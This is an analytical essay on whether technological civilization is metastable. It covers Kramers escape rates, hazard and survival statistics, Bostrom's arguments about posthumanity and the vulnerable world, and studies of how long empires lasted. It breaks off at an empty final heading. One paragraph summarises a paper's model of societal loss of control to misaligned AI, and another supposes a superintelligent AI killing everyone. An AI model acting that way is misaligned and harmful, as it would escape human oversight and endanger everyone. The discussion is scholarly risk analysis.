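# Is technological civilization metastable? What the historical record of societal collapse shows

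## What it means to call a civilization metastable

In physics and chemistry, a system is metastable if it persists under ordinary disturbances but is liable to move to a different condition after a large enough or rare enough one. Some writers on humanity's long-term future apply the idea, though not always the word, to technological civilization as a whole. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) treats the present human condition as a narrow band among all possible levels of technological development, and argues that humanity is less likely to stay within the band over longer periods. The lasting departures would be extinction and a radical transformation of the human condition through technology, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI.

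Both supporters and critics of this view can appeal to history. Rome fell and the great cities of the Classic Maya emptied, which suggests that complex societies do not last. Yet the world now has far more people and technology than it had then, which suggests that these collapses did little harm to the species as a whole. To learn more from the record, we need to know what kind of thing is supposed to be metastable, what would count as its ending, and what pattern of endings metastability would produce.

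### The ball and the ridge

A ball on a hilly track can be unstable, stable or metastable, depending on where it sits. Suppose the track has two hollows separated by a ridge, a shallow one high up and a deeper one at the track's lowest point. On top of the ridge the ball is unstable, because the slightest push sends it down one side and it does not come back. At the bottom of the deeper hollow it is stable. In the shallow hollow it is metastable, because it rolls back after a small push, but a push hard enough to carry it over the ridge leaves it in the deeper hollow. An observer who knows only that the ball has been in the shallow hollow for a long time cannot tell how high the ridge is, because the ball may have received only gentle pushes.

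Now suppose that the track shakes all the time, at random. How long will the ball stay where it is? Physicists call this the Kramers problem, after the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers, and the standard answer is

k ≈ A × exp(−B/D)

Here k is the rate of leaving, so 1/k is the average wait. B is the height of the barrier, measured from the floor of the hollow to the top of the ridge. D is the strength of the disturbances, which for a particle in a liquid is proportional to temperature. A sets the basic rate and depends on the shape of the track. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, a review of the mathematics, gives its value for the simplest case, in which the wait is longer when the hollow and the ridge curve more gently. The chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff proposed the exponential part for chemical reactions, and Svante Arrhenius gave it a physical justification. Kramers and Henry Eyring later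 worked out A. A full proof in more than one dimension came only in 2004.

Because B and D are in an exponent, small changes in either have large effects. If the barrier is ten times the strength of the disturbances, lowering it by a fifth makes escape about seven times as frequent, and doubling the disturbances instead makes it about 150 times as frequent. The formula does not include the depth of the lower hollow, which affects only the return, since a ball in a deeper hollow has a higher wall to climb. The extreme case is an absorbing state, such as extinction, which nothing can leave.

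This physical picture is an analogy when applied to societies. No social quantity corresponds to energy, and nobody has measured how high the barrier was for the Roman Empire. A "deeper" valley is harder to leave, but not necessarily better or worse. Unlike a ball in a valley, people can also see trouble coming and raise or lower the barrier themselves.

The physics also depends on conditions that societies may not meet. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains that a single escape rate exists only when the barrier is high compared with the disturbances, so that the particle settles back many times before it escapes and forgets where it started. If the barrier is no higher than the disturbances, the particle crosses before it has settled, the waiting time depends on the starting point, and no single rate describes it. A society struck by a second famine before recovering from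 the first may be in that position. Kramers' formula also assumes a steady jitter, whereas wars and epidemics come in bursts. Physicists have a separate theory for bursts. *Poisson-noise induced escape from a metastable state* (2010) treats a particle that leaves its hollow when one sufficiently large burst throws it over the barrier, and names population extinction among the phenomena that involve escape of this general kind.

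When applied to societies, the term "metastable" still separates the strength of the shocks a society faces from its resilience, which is how strong a shock it can absorb and still recover. Accounts of collapse tend to treat the two as one. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *The vulnerability of aging states*, where the resilience of a state is harder to spot than the conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts it suffers.

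### Hazard and survival

Lifespans are one place where a barrier might leave a trace. Statisticians describe lifespans with two linked quantities. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that something ends, given that it has lasted until then. The survival function, S(t), is the share of a group that is still going after t years. If the hazard is constant,

S(t) = exp(−ht)

If every state in a group faces a constant hazard of half a percent a year, the average lifespan is 200 years, half the states have ended after about 139 years, and roughly one in 150 lasts a thousand years. Those few survivors need not be any sturdier than the rest, because a state in its twentieth year is exactly as likely to end in the next year as one in its two-hundredth.

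A fixed barrier under steady disturbances leads to this curve. Berglund's sketch of the proof divides time into equal stretches and treats each as an attempt to escape. Earlier attempts don't affect later ones, so each has the same small probability p of success, and the chance that the ball is still in the hollow after n stretches is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very nearly the exponential above, and the match becomes exact in the limit of weak disturbances.

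An eroding barrier gives a different curve. Suppose B shrinks by a fixed amount c each year while the disturbances stay the same. Putting B − ct into the escape formula gives

h(t) = h(0) × exp(ct/D)

and the hazard itself now grows exponentially. If it begins at 0.2 percent a year and the barrier loses one unit of D per century, the hazard reaches about 0.5 percent after a hundred years and 1.5 percent after two hundred. Actuaries know this shape as Gompertz's law, which fits adult human mortality fairly well.

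Inferring the mechanism from the curve is much less safe than inferring the curve from the mechanism, because many processes with no barrier also produce a constant hazard. Radioactive atoms do, and so would a set of cities that differed in every other respect but were equally exposed to an asteroid too large for any of them to withstand. Businesses come close too. *The mortality of companies* cites work that found the lifespans of Italian, Spanish and French firms to be roughly exponential, and nobody takes this to prove that firms are metastable.

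Pooling states with different levels of risk can also hide how each state's risk changes over time. If half of all states face a hazard of 2 percent a year and the other half 0.2 percent, the hazard for the whole group starts at 1.1 percent and drops below half a percent within a century. It drops because the fragile states tend to collapse first, even though no individual state has become safer. If every state were also weakening with age, the two effects could cancel out and keep the group's hazard constant. In *Cliophysics*, Cherif and Barley (2010) applied the engineering theory of component failure to the political systems of African countries. They found that failure rates rose with time in some systems, fell in others, and in others peaked in the middle or followed a U shape, so an average over the group may not describe any of them.

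A rising hazard is also ambiguous, because either stronger disturbances or a lower barrier could cause it. Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose with age for about two centuries and then leveled off, and they interpret the rise as a sign of declining resilience. Droughts are an unlikely alternative explanation, because their timing doesn't depend on a state's age and their effects should average out across states founded in different centuries. But a state's own growth may bring longer borders and more rivals, whose effects would not average out. Some hazards may also fall with age. The essayist Nassim Taleb argues that the longer a human venture, such as a civilization, has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. He was extending "Lindy's Law," which Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, traces to a New York delicatessen where comedians guessed how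 long one another's shows would run.

### What it is that lasts

A hazard rate is always the hazard of something in particular, and writers on collapse switch freely between units of very different sizes.

"Polity" is the broadest term, covering any organized political unit from a city-state to an empire. "State" is narrower. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, defines a state as a set of centralized institutions that extract resources by coercion from the population of a bounded territory and impose rules on it. Kemp collected start and end dates for more than 440 states over some 5,000 years, and chose states because they are easier to date than "civilizations," a word with few accepted definitions. Kemp left out thirty polities because their dates or their statehood were too doubtful, so the dataset omits some of the most famous collapses, including those of the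 Maya, the Indus Valley civilization and Minoan Crete.

A civilization can contain many polities and outlast all of them. Historians such as Arnold Toynbee and Oswald Spengler wrote of the deaths of civilizations, meaning the end of a tradition in art, literature and thought. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) objects that this usage is vague and relies on an unstated judgment about which cultures are refined. He also accepts the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's point that a great deal always carries over from the supposedly dead civilization to the next. Tainter defines a civilization as the cultural system of a complex society, which disappears only when the complexity does.

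Global technological civilization is the worldwide system of states, industry, science and trade that keeps modern technology running. There has been only one, it is a few centuries old at most, and it has not ended. With no comparable past cases from which to estimate a base rate, anyone arguing from history has to use evidence from smaller societies and justify the comparison.

### Termination, collapse and extinction

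The endings vary as much as the units do. A termination is any end of a polity. An end date in Kemp's data may mark the breakdown of political, economic and social institutions together. It may also mark a change of political form, as when the Roman Republic became the Empire, or only a new ruling house after a coup in China. In some of these terminations, most people would have kept farming the same fields and paying much the same taxes.

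Tainter says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity." "Established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or been developing toward it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter classes Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades. A slower or smaller loss counts as weakness or decline, and by this definition the Byzantine and Ottoman empires ended without collapsing. The signs of collapse include less specialization of work, weaker central control, less trade, less monumental building, less flow of information and a smaller territory under one government.

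Tainter's definition leaves out whether people were worse off. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* points out that if collapse meant only the flattening of hierarchies or the breakup of systems of government, it would include the breakup of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people would celebrate. It instead defines collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its population's basic needs. This is closer to what most people fear, but it is harder to identify in the archaeological record, where abandoned palaces are easier to find than hungry households. Tainter's definition is therefore more usable for comparing ancient cases.

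Extinction differs in kind from both because it is permanent. In Bostrom's example of a recoverable collapse, a pandemic kills 95 percent of humanity or more while a few groups manage to quarantine themselves. Global civilization would very probably break down, but in principle the survivors' descendants could rebuild it. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery. It can be human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including a collapse from which nobody could ever rebuild.

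Tainter describes collapse as a rapid change "from one structurally stable level to another," which resembles a ball crossing a ridge, but on a smaller scale than the crossing at issue for humanity as a whole. A broad valley can contain many small hollows, and a ball may move among them for a long time without crossing the valley's rim. Berglund notes that mathematicians group the hollows in such landscapes into a hierarchy, with escape times that depend on the level. In this picture, the fall of a state or a collapse followed by recovery is a move within the valley, while an exit is a crossing of the rim. Frequent moves within the valley therefore do not by themselves show that the rim is low, and many states could fall even if the species were very safe.

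### What the record has to settle

The historical evidence has to show roughly how often shocks large enough to matter occur. It also has to show whether societies recovered afterward and which parts of them recovered, since a population can return to its old size centuries before anyone restores the government or the lost techniques. Finally, it has to show whether resilience declines with age. Lifespans alone cannot establish this, so the evidence must also include some sign that societies weakened before they collapsed.

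The present differs most from the past in which exits are open. No earlier society had the means to transform the human condition within a lifetime, or to end it. If two exits are open at once, their hazards add. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year and transformation one of 0.4 percent. The present condition then lasts 200 years on average, and the chance that it ends in extinction is one in five, however long it lasts. Halving both hazards would double the average duration without changing the chance of extinction, while halving only the extinction hazard would add about 22 years to the average and cut that chance to one in nine.

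## The argument that the present condition must end

The hazards in that illustration were constant, which alone guarantees that the present condition will end. In *The Future of Humanity*, circulated as a draft in 2007, Bostrom reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. He argues first that technology will eventually make a transformation possible, and then that even a small recurring chance of leaving the present condition adds up over a long enough time. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show when the present condition will end, and the conclusion depends heavily on how one defines that condition.

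### From completion to transformation

Technical knowledge has tended to accumulate, so each generation starts from a more advanced point than the one before. Bostrom extends this trend in his Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the piles rise first, but if you keep pouring, the box fills.

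The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible yet too difficult for any amount of research to achieve, or people might never develop it even though research continues. The conjecture also covers only what people become able to do. A society that could extend life to 500 years might choose not to, so the argument also needs the premise that somebody will use at least one transforming technology on a large scale.

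Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction; recurrent collapse, in which civilization falls and rises again without end; a plateau, in which technology levels off near today's level or somewhat above it; and a transformation he calls "posthumanity." A condition counts as posthuman if it has any one of several features, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering becoming rare. Any other change of similar size also counts.

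Recurrent collapse and the plateau are the two families of scenarios in which humanity remains in its present condition, and he finds both unlikely in the long run. Recurrent collapse requires a cause that brings down every advanced civilization, including the lucky and well-governed ones, but is never strong enough to kill everyone. Most explanations of past collapses fail this test, because some later civilization would probably avoid the problem or solve it.

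A plateau near today's level would mean that technology stopped just when it was changing unusually fast. If the world economy kept growing at the pace of the half century before Bostrom wrote, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100. A somewhat higher plateau avoids that coincidence, but something must still hold technology there. The laws of physics appear to permit a posthuman condition. Difficulty alone would only delay it, provided that people can divide the work into feasible steps. Progress would be permanently blocked only if the necessary systems were too complex and too intolerant of error to build by trial and error. This would have to be true of biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence alike, since any one of them might be enough to reach a posthuman condition.

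The remaining possibility is that people turn against further development. They would have to enforce that decision on every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, without using tools that would themselves transform the human condition, such as worldwide mind control.

### How fast the risk would have to fall

Divide the future into periods, and let pₙ be the chance of an exit in period n, given that none has happened before. The chance that humanity is still in its present condition after N periods is

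S(N) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

If every pₙ is below 1, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit. An infinite sum makes an exit certain because 1 − p is never larger than exp(−p), so S(N) is never larger than exp(−(p₁ + … + p_N)), which goes to zero as the sum grows. If the sum is finite, the terms after some point add up to less than one half. Humanity has a positive chance of still being in the present condition at that point and, if it is, a better than even chance of never leaving it.

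Bostrom states that recurrent collapse will end "with probability one" unless the chance of a breakout falls to zero quickly enough. Three examples show what "quickly enough" means.

| Chance of exit in period n | Still inside after 10 periods | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

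In the last row, each factor 1 − 1/(n + 1)² equals n(n + 2)/(n + 1)². When the factors are multiplied, most of the terms cancel, leaving (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)), which approaches one half. The middle row is more surprising, because an exit is certain even though the risk falls toward zero. Lindy's Law leads to the same result. If a civilization's expected remaining life grows in proportion to its age, its hazard rate falls in proportion to one over its age. The sum of those hazards grows without limit, so the civilization would eventually end even though each century would be safer than the one before.

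The present condition could last forever if the hazard, the annual risk of leaving it, declines exponentially. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every century, it adds up to about 1.44 over all time, and the chance of never leaving is exp(−1.44), or about 24 percent. If it starts at 0.2 percent a year and halves at the same rate, the chance is about 75 percent. Even when a model implies that the condition must end, a person using it can doubt that the model is right. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that humanity has already reached a condition with no exit should put the chance of staying forever at 10 percent or more, however high the hazard would be otherwise.

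The argument does not need an infinite series in practice, because the Earth will not last forever. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) notes that the Sun's growing heat and size will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years. Humanity would then have to die out or leave, and leaving may well require a transformation. An eventual exit from the present condition is therefore close to certain, but this is useless for planning, as is the infinite product. If the chance of exit is 1 percent per period, humanity has a 37 percent chance of remaining in its present condition after 100 periods. That is 1,000 years if a period is a decade and 100 million years if it is a million years, and the argument gives no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

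### Which exit comes first

It is equally silent on the direction. Let extinction have a constant hazard a and transformation a constant hazard b. The chance that neither has happened by time t is exp(−(a + b)t), and the chance of extinction in the next short interval dt is a × dt. Adding up over all times gives

P(extinction first) = ∫₀^∞ a × exp(−(a + b)t) dt = a/(a + b)

With the earlier figures of 0.1 and 0.4 percent a year, the formula gives the one chance in five. It still works if the two hazards change over time, as long as their ratio stays the same and an exit eventually happens. If the ratio changes, the result also depends on when it changes. For example, if transformation is impossible for the first hundred years but the earlier figures otherwise apply, the probability that extinction comes first is about 28 percent.

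Real estimates of a and b are scarce. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent. This equals a constant hazard of about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, extinction comes before transformation about 15 percent of the time if the hazard of transformation is 0.4 percent a year, and 64 percent of the time if it is 0.04 percent. Leslie's estimate rests partly on a disputed argument about humanity's place in the order of births, and Bostrom warns that people who consider the danger severe are more likely to write books about it.

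The formula also requires the exits to be distinct, but they may overlap. Baum and colleagues point out that a technological breakthrough could lead to catastrophe. If a superintelligent AI killed everyone soon after its creation, one could count the event as a transformation or as an extinction, and the choice changes both a and b. Unlike extinction, a transformation also need not be permanent. Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilization might return to a human condition.

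### Where the present condition ends

Transformation, unlike extinction, has no clear boundary. Bostrom's human condition includes both hunter-gatherers and software engineers, even though he accepts that language, agriculture and perhaps industry changed human life significantly. By his figures, there are at least a thousand times more people now than in the early days of the species, and they live perhaps three times as long. Someone who drew the boundary at farming would say that humanity left the human condition about 10,000 years ago, while someone who required all of his posthuman features, instead of any one of them, might expect the present condition to last much longer. He concedes that his definition is vague and arbitrary.

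The same difficulty appears in the scheme of Baum and colleagues, who divide the future into status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical trajectories. Their status quo is close to the plateau, and their catastrophes include both extinction and disasters that some people survive. Expansion into space has its own class, but recurrent collapse does not, because it is a series of catastrophes and recoveries. They also define human civilization as any civilization that traces back to the present population, even one led by robots. If digital minds replaced biological humans, civilization would continue in this scheme, but the human condition would end in Bostrom's.

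Baum and colleagues call the limits of the status quo "fuzzy." "Status quo" could mean that the state of the world stays the same or that its trends continue, and over long periods these are incompatible. At 2 percent growth a year, world output would multiply about 400 million times in a thousand years. They define the status quo as a world that present-day observers would broadly recognize, and they doubt that even this can last into the distant future. Their reasons include past mass extinctions, the current speed of change, and the earlier transformations brought by agriculture and industry. They admit that they may be underestimating how resilient civilization is or how hard radical breakthroughs will be, but they think people living within the status quo could at least as easily overestimate both.

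Growth of this kind raises a problem for calling the present condition metastable, because a system can leave its current state gradually, without a shock or a barrier to cross, like a ball rolling slowly down a gentle slope. One of Bostrom's two paths to posthumanity is gradual in this way, and the other is a sudden leap. A proof that the present condition must end would therefore show only that it is temporary. Showing that it is metastable also requires evidence that something pulls humanity back after ordinary disturbances.

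Technological civilization could also end without extinction or transformation. *Living with the Land*, one of ten scenarios in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), describes a world after the peak of high technology. People live by subsistence with simple tools, and their rituals and oral traditions discourage anything more advanced. They would still be in the human condition by any of Bostrom's tests. Even if no advanced civilization could ever arise again, humanity would have neither gone extinct nor been transformed. The claim that technological civilization must end in one of those two ways therefore needs the further premise that such a world would not last.

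### Could a world government hold the plateau?

Bostrom thinks a plateau would be somewhat more durable than recurrent collapse, because it is compatible with complete stasis. A very stable political system with extensive surveillance might choose to keep things as they are. In a shorter essay with the same title, also from 2009, Bostrom describes a "singleton," a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. In the past, a country that halted its development risked invasion or forced reform by rivals that kept developing. A singleton would have no outside rivals, and new surveillance technology might protect it from revolt.

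This seriously challenges the idea that competition will always push technology forward. But a regime that blocks transformation prevents only one of the ways the plateau could end. Setting b to zero in the formula above makes the chance that extinction comes first equal to a/a, or 1, for any constant a above zero. To hold the plateau forever, the regime would also have to make the risk of extinction fall fast enough. That might require new technology, for example to deflect asteroids, but the regime's purpose is to limit new technology.

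Bostrom's reasons for expecting the extinction risk to fall include planning by a superintelligence, self-sustaining colonies in space, and the possibility that humanity will already have survived the most dangerous inventions. These are of limited help here, because the first and last involve going beyond the plateau, and the colonies might too. The regime might also be a transformation in itself. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could control even the direction of human evolution, and people living under that much control might already have left the present condition. None of this rules out such a regime lasting a few thousand years, which would be long by the standards of any government so far.

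### The vulnerable world

A decade later, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gave a reason the risk might rise instead of falling. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

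The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

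His best-known example is a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but physicists did not know this when they first thought of a chain reaction. Other vulnerabilities could lead to disaster without anyone intending harm. If each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, fear alone might start a war. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating could be ruinous. A technology might also have a hidden danger. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test, other scientists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite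 the atmosphere.

The hypothesis differs from the earlier argument in both outcomes. Devastation can fall far short of extinction, and stronger policing and global governance might prevent it without any transformation. Easily made nuclear weapons could be the unusual cause that recurrent collapse requires, because every industrial civilization would face the problem and it need not kill everyone. Bostrom imagines society disintegrating until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returning once people relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity. The cycle would continue until some civilization learned to police the technology or a worse war left no survivors.

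A dangerous technology becomes a threat sooner when more people have it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models this using the number of people or groups who have a civilization-ending technology and the chance that each will trigger it, on purpose or by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it each year. With 1,000 holders, civilization has an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years. With a million, it has a 63 percent chance of ending in the first year. Defensive technology helps by reducing the number of holders who could succeed.

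*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions both of these quantities. It argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technological development will continue. On the first point, Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A first strike or runaway climate change could also happen without any of them. The second point is consistent with the hypothesis, which applies only if development continues. Bostrom considers a complete halt unrealistic and thinks a permanent one would also be an existential catastrophe.

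The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. He argues that researchers could study how technologies depend on one another, map the possibilities in advance, and use the map to find the black balls and avoid drawing them. He adds that "technological development continues" is ambiguous, because development can continue in many directions. Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures that give clues to their color, and he recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. They disagree mainly about how much anyone can foresee, and Castle Bravo is a discouraging case, since specialists misjudged a device they had designed themselves. A good map would also be dangerous to publish. In Bostrom's thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep the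 easy bomb secret without telling them about it.

Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes radicalizes many of the people in it, and he fears that more surveillance would radicalize others. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing attackers a given weapon would require. If the number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the pool of attackers matters only when the number required lies between the new pool size and the old one. The chance of that is log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5 percent. The same arithmetic implies that doubling the residual through surveillance would do limited harm, so it weakens both Ćirković's proposal and his worry about surveillance.

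Surveillance has drawn the most criticism. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and he acknowledges that it could entrench a despotic government. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum post critical of his case for stronger states, replied that Bostrom calls for such measures only if we assume a sufficiently destructive technology exists. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The objections to surveillance therefore mainly concern what to do if the world is vulnerable, and have much less bearing on whether it is.

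Civilization might also become vulnerable without a black ball. Manheim (2020) argues in *The fragile world hypothesis* that growing complexity may inevitably make societies fragile. The EA Forum entry *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* defines this as the idea that indefinite technological development would increase fragility until a shock large enough for complete collapse became almost certain. Better policing of individuals would do little to reduce this fragility. In the picture of the ball and the ridge, fragility lowers the ridge until an ordinary disturbance can push the ball over it, whereas a black ball is a stronger disturbance.

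*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes an argument of the same form about AI. If AI systems become capable enough and people give them broad access and permissions, society will eventually live in a "state of vulnerability," in which misalignment or a malfunction could set off a loss of control. By the paper's definition, a world stays safe if no loss of control occurs during a system's whole period of service. If the chance of a trigger is one in 10,000 each month, the cumulative chance over ten years is only about 1.2 percent. But if people replace each retired system with an equally vulnerable one, the cumulative chance reaches about 70 percent after a thousand years.

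## How long states and empires have lasted

The argument from accumulating risk doesn't show when a collapse will happen, because it includes no estimate of the risk. To estimate a hazard rate, researchers need many examples of something ending, and states and empires are the best-documented candidates. Since 2011, several researchers have collected the start and end dates of past polities and fitted survival curves to them. They broadly agree that the average polity lasted between two and three centuries. They disagree about whether states age, meaning that an old state is more likely than a young one to end in the next year. If states do age, the ridge in the ball-and-ridge picture is wearing down, rather than keeping a fixed height as it would under a constant hazard.

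### Evidence for a constant risk

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, published the first of these studies in 2011. He analyzed 41 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600 and found that their lifespans roughly followed an exponential curve with a mean of about 220 years. The durations came from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, whose *Size and duration of empires: growth-decline curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.* (1978) covers the older half of the list. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints all 41. The shortest-lived empire, the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia, lasted 30 years, and the longest-lived, Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted 1,000. Half lasted 130 years or less. Arbesman acknowledged that more elaborate formulas would fit better, but the exponential has only one number to estimate.

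Anders Sandberg, who studies humanity's long-term future, extended the analysis to several other datasets. According to *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, he got the same result and concluded that civilizations do not age. Harper's description of Sandberg's 2023 work, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, includes the qualification that a civilization changes its surroundings as it develops, in ways that can endanger it, so its risk may increase with time even if nothing inside it has worn out. "No aging" in this sense is a claim about causes and is compatible with a rising risk.

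Harper's sample is 87 agrarian civilizations from 3000 BC to AD 1000, which lasted from 14 to 1,150 years. Harper counted how many survived to each of several evenly spaced ages and fitted an exponential curve, which gave a constant 0.35 percent risk of ending each year. Harper also reports a half-life of about 82 years, but a risk of 0.35 percent a year implies about 198. The evidence is only partly new, because the sample comes from a list that Kemp published in 2019, building on Arbesman's work.

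*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) is the largest study to find a constant risk. It uses 168 empires from a database that economists compiled to study trade. Their lifespans had a mean of 298 years, a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. These figures closely fit an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean and the median is about 69 percent of the mean, or 207 years here.

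If the hazard is constant, it equals one divided by the mean lifespan. A mean of 298 years gives 1/298, or 0.34 percent a year, and the chance of lasting a century is exp(−100/298), or 71 percent. The same calculation for the other samples gives:

| Sample | Mean lifespan | Hazard per year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 500 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman, 41 empires | 220 years | 0.45% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
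| Harper, 87 civilizations | 286 years | 0.35% | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| Ciliberti, 168 empires | 298 years | 0.34% | 71% | 19% | 3.5% |

Ciliberti and Harper both use the Red Queen effect to explain why centuries of experience would not make a state safer. A state may learn from its crises, but its rivals also learn, so its chances of survival need not improve. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named the effect after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

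### How well the exponential curve fits

Ciliberti checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between the observed and theoretical curves and gives the probability, p, of a gap at least that wide if the theory is true. Researchers usually reject a theory when p is below 0.05. Ciliberti got 0.71 and calls this strong evidence for the exponential model, but states more accurately in a footnote that a high p-value shows only a lack of evidence against the model.

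Even the p-value of 0.71 is probably too high. The standard test assumes that the theoretical curve was chosen without looking at the data, but Ciliberti set its mean to the 298 years observed in the same 168 empires. Fitting the curve this way narrows the gap between it and the data, which raises p. Hubert Lilliefors published corrected thresholds for this situation in the 1960s, but Ciliberti does not mention using them. With 168 empires, a p-value of 0.71 corresponds to a gap of about 5 percentage points. The corrected p-value for that gap is roughly one half, so the exponential model still passes easily.

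The durations that Discover lists for Arbesman's empires pass the standard test for an exponential distribution, with a p-value of about 0.08, but fail the corrected test, with a p-value of about 0.02. They differ from an exponential curve with the same mean by up to 19 percentage points, with the widest gap just before age 60. The curve predicts that eight or nine of the 41 empires would end within 50 years, but only two did.

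Harper's sample has a similar shortage of short-lived civilizations. The fitted curve starts at about 107 civilizations, although the sample has only 87, and does not fall to 87 until about age 58. The fit would make sense if almost none ended before that age and the risk was constant afterward.

Young empires may really have been safer, or many short-lived empires may be missing from the list. Taagepera multiplied each empire's size by its duration to measure its impact on history, and left out those that scored below the equivalent of 100,000 square kilometers held for a century. An empire that held 200,000 square kilometers for 40 years would not have qualified. The surviving records have a similar bias, since a kingdom that lasted one generation had less time to leave any.

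Missing records can make a state look more durable than it was. Ciliberti's curve predicts that about six of the 168 empires would last 1,000 years, and at least five did. But two of them, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, lasted around 2,000 years, and the curve predicts only about 0.2 empires that old. Taagepera suspected that Elam seemed so durable because historians know little about the periods when it broke down.

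### Evidence for aging

Scheffer and colleagues found that risk rises for about two centuries and then levels off. They used 324 states from Kemp's MOROS dataset, which date from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and 291 polities from Seshat, an online databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. Kemp, a co-author, describes the study in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Because historians dispute many of the dates, the researchers used both the earliest and latest credible estimates for each state's beginning and end. The rise in risk remained when they repeated the analysis without dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because succession disputes break them up or the family loses power.

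The two databases overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kemp drew on Taagepera's surveys and Seshat when compiling MOROS. An error in a commonly accepted date could therefore appear in both databases.

The risk that a state would end rose with age but then leveled off, which allowed a few states to last much longer than the rest. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* contrasts this with a person's risk of dying, which doubles about every six or seven years, so that few people live past 100. The title of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is therefore misleading, because it suggests that a state is due to end at about that age. Suppose a state's risk of ending climbs steadily from 0.2 percent a year at its founding to 0.5 percent at age 200 and then stays there. A new state would last about 250 years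 on average, and a state that had already reached 200 would last another 200 on average.

The result may be more naturally described as a temporary advantage of youth. In a passage that Resilience quotes, Scheffer and colleagues say new states have "some benefit of youth" that fades over about 200 years. This description does not assume that something inside the state is deteriorating.

The leveling off may mean that states stop weakening after two centuries. It may instead mean that every state continues to weaken, and average vulnerability stays flat only because the fragile states have already ended. For the same reason, the early rise in the average may understate how quickly the typical state weakened.

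### Why the studies disagree

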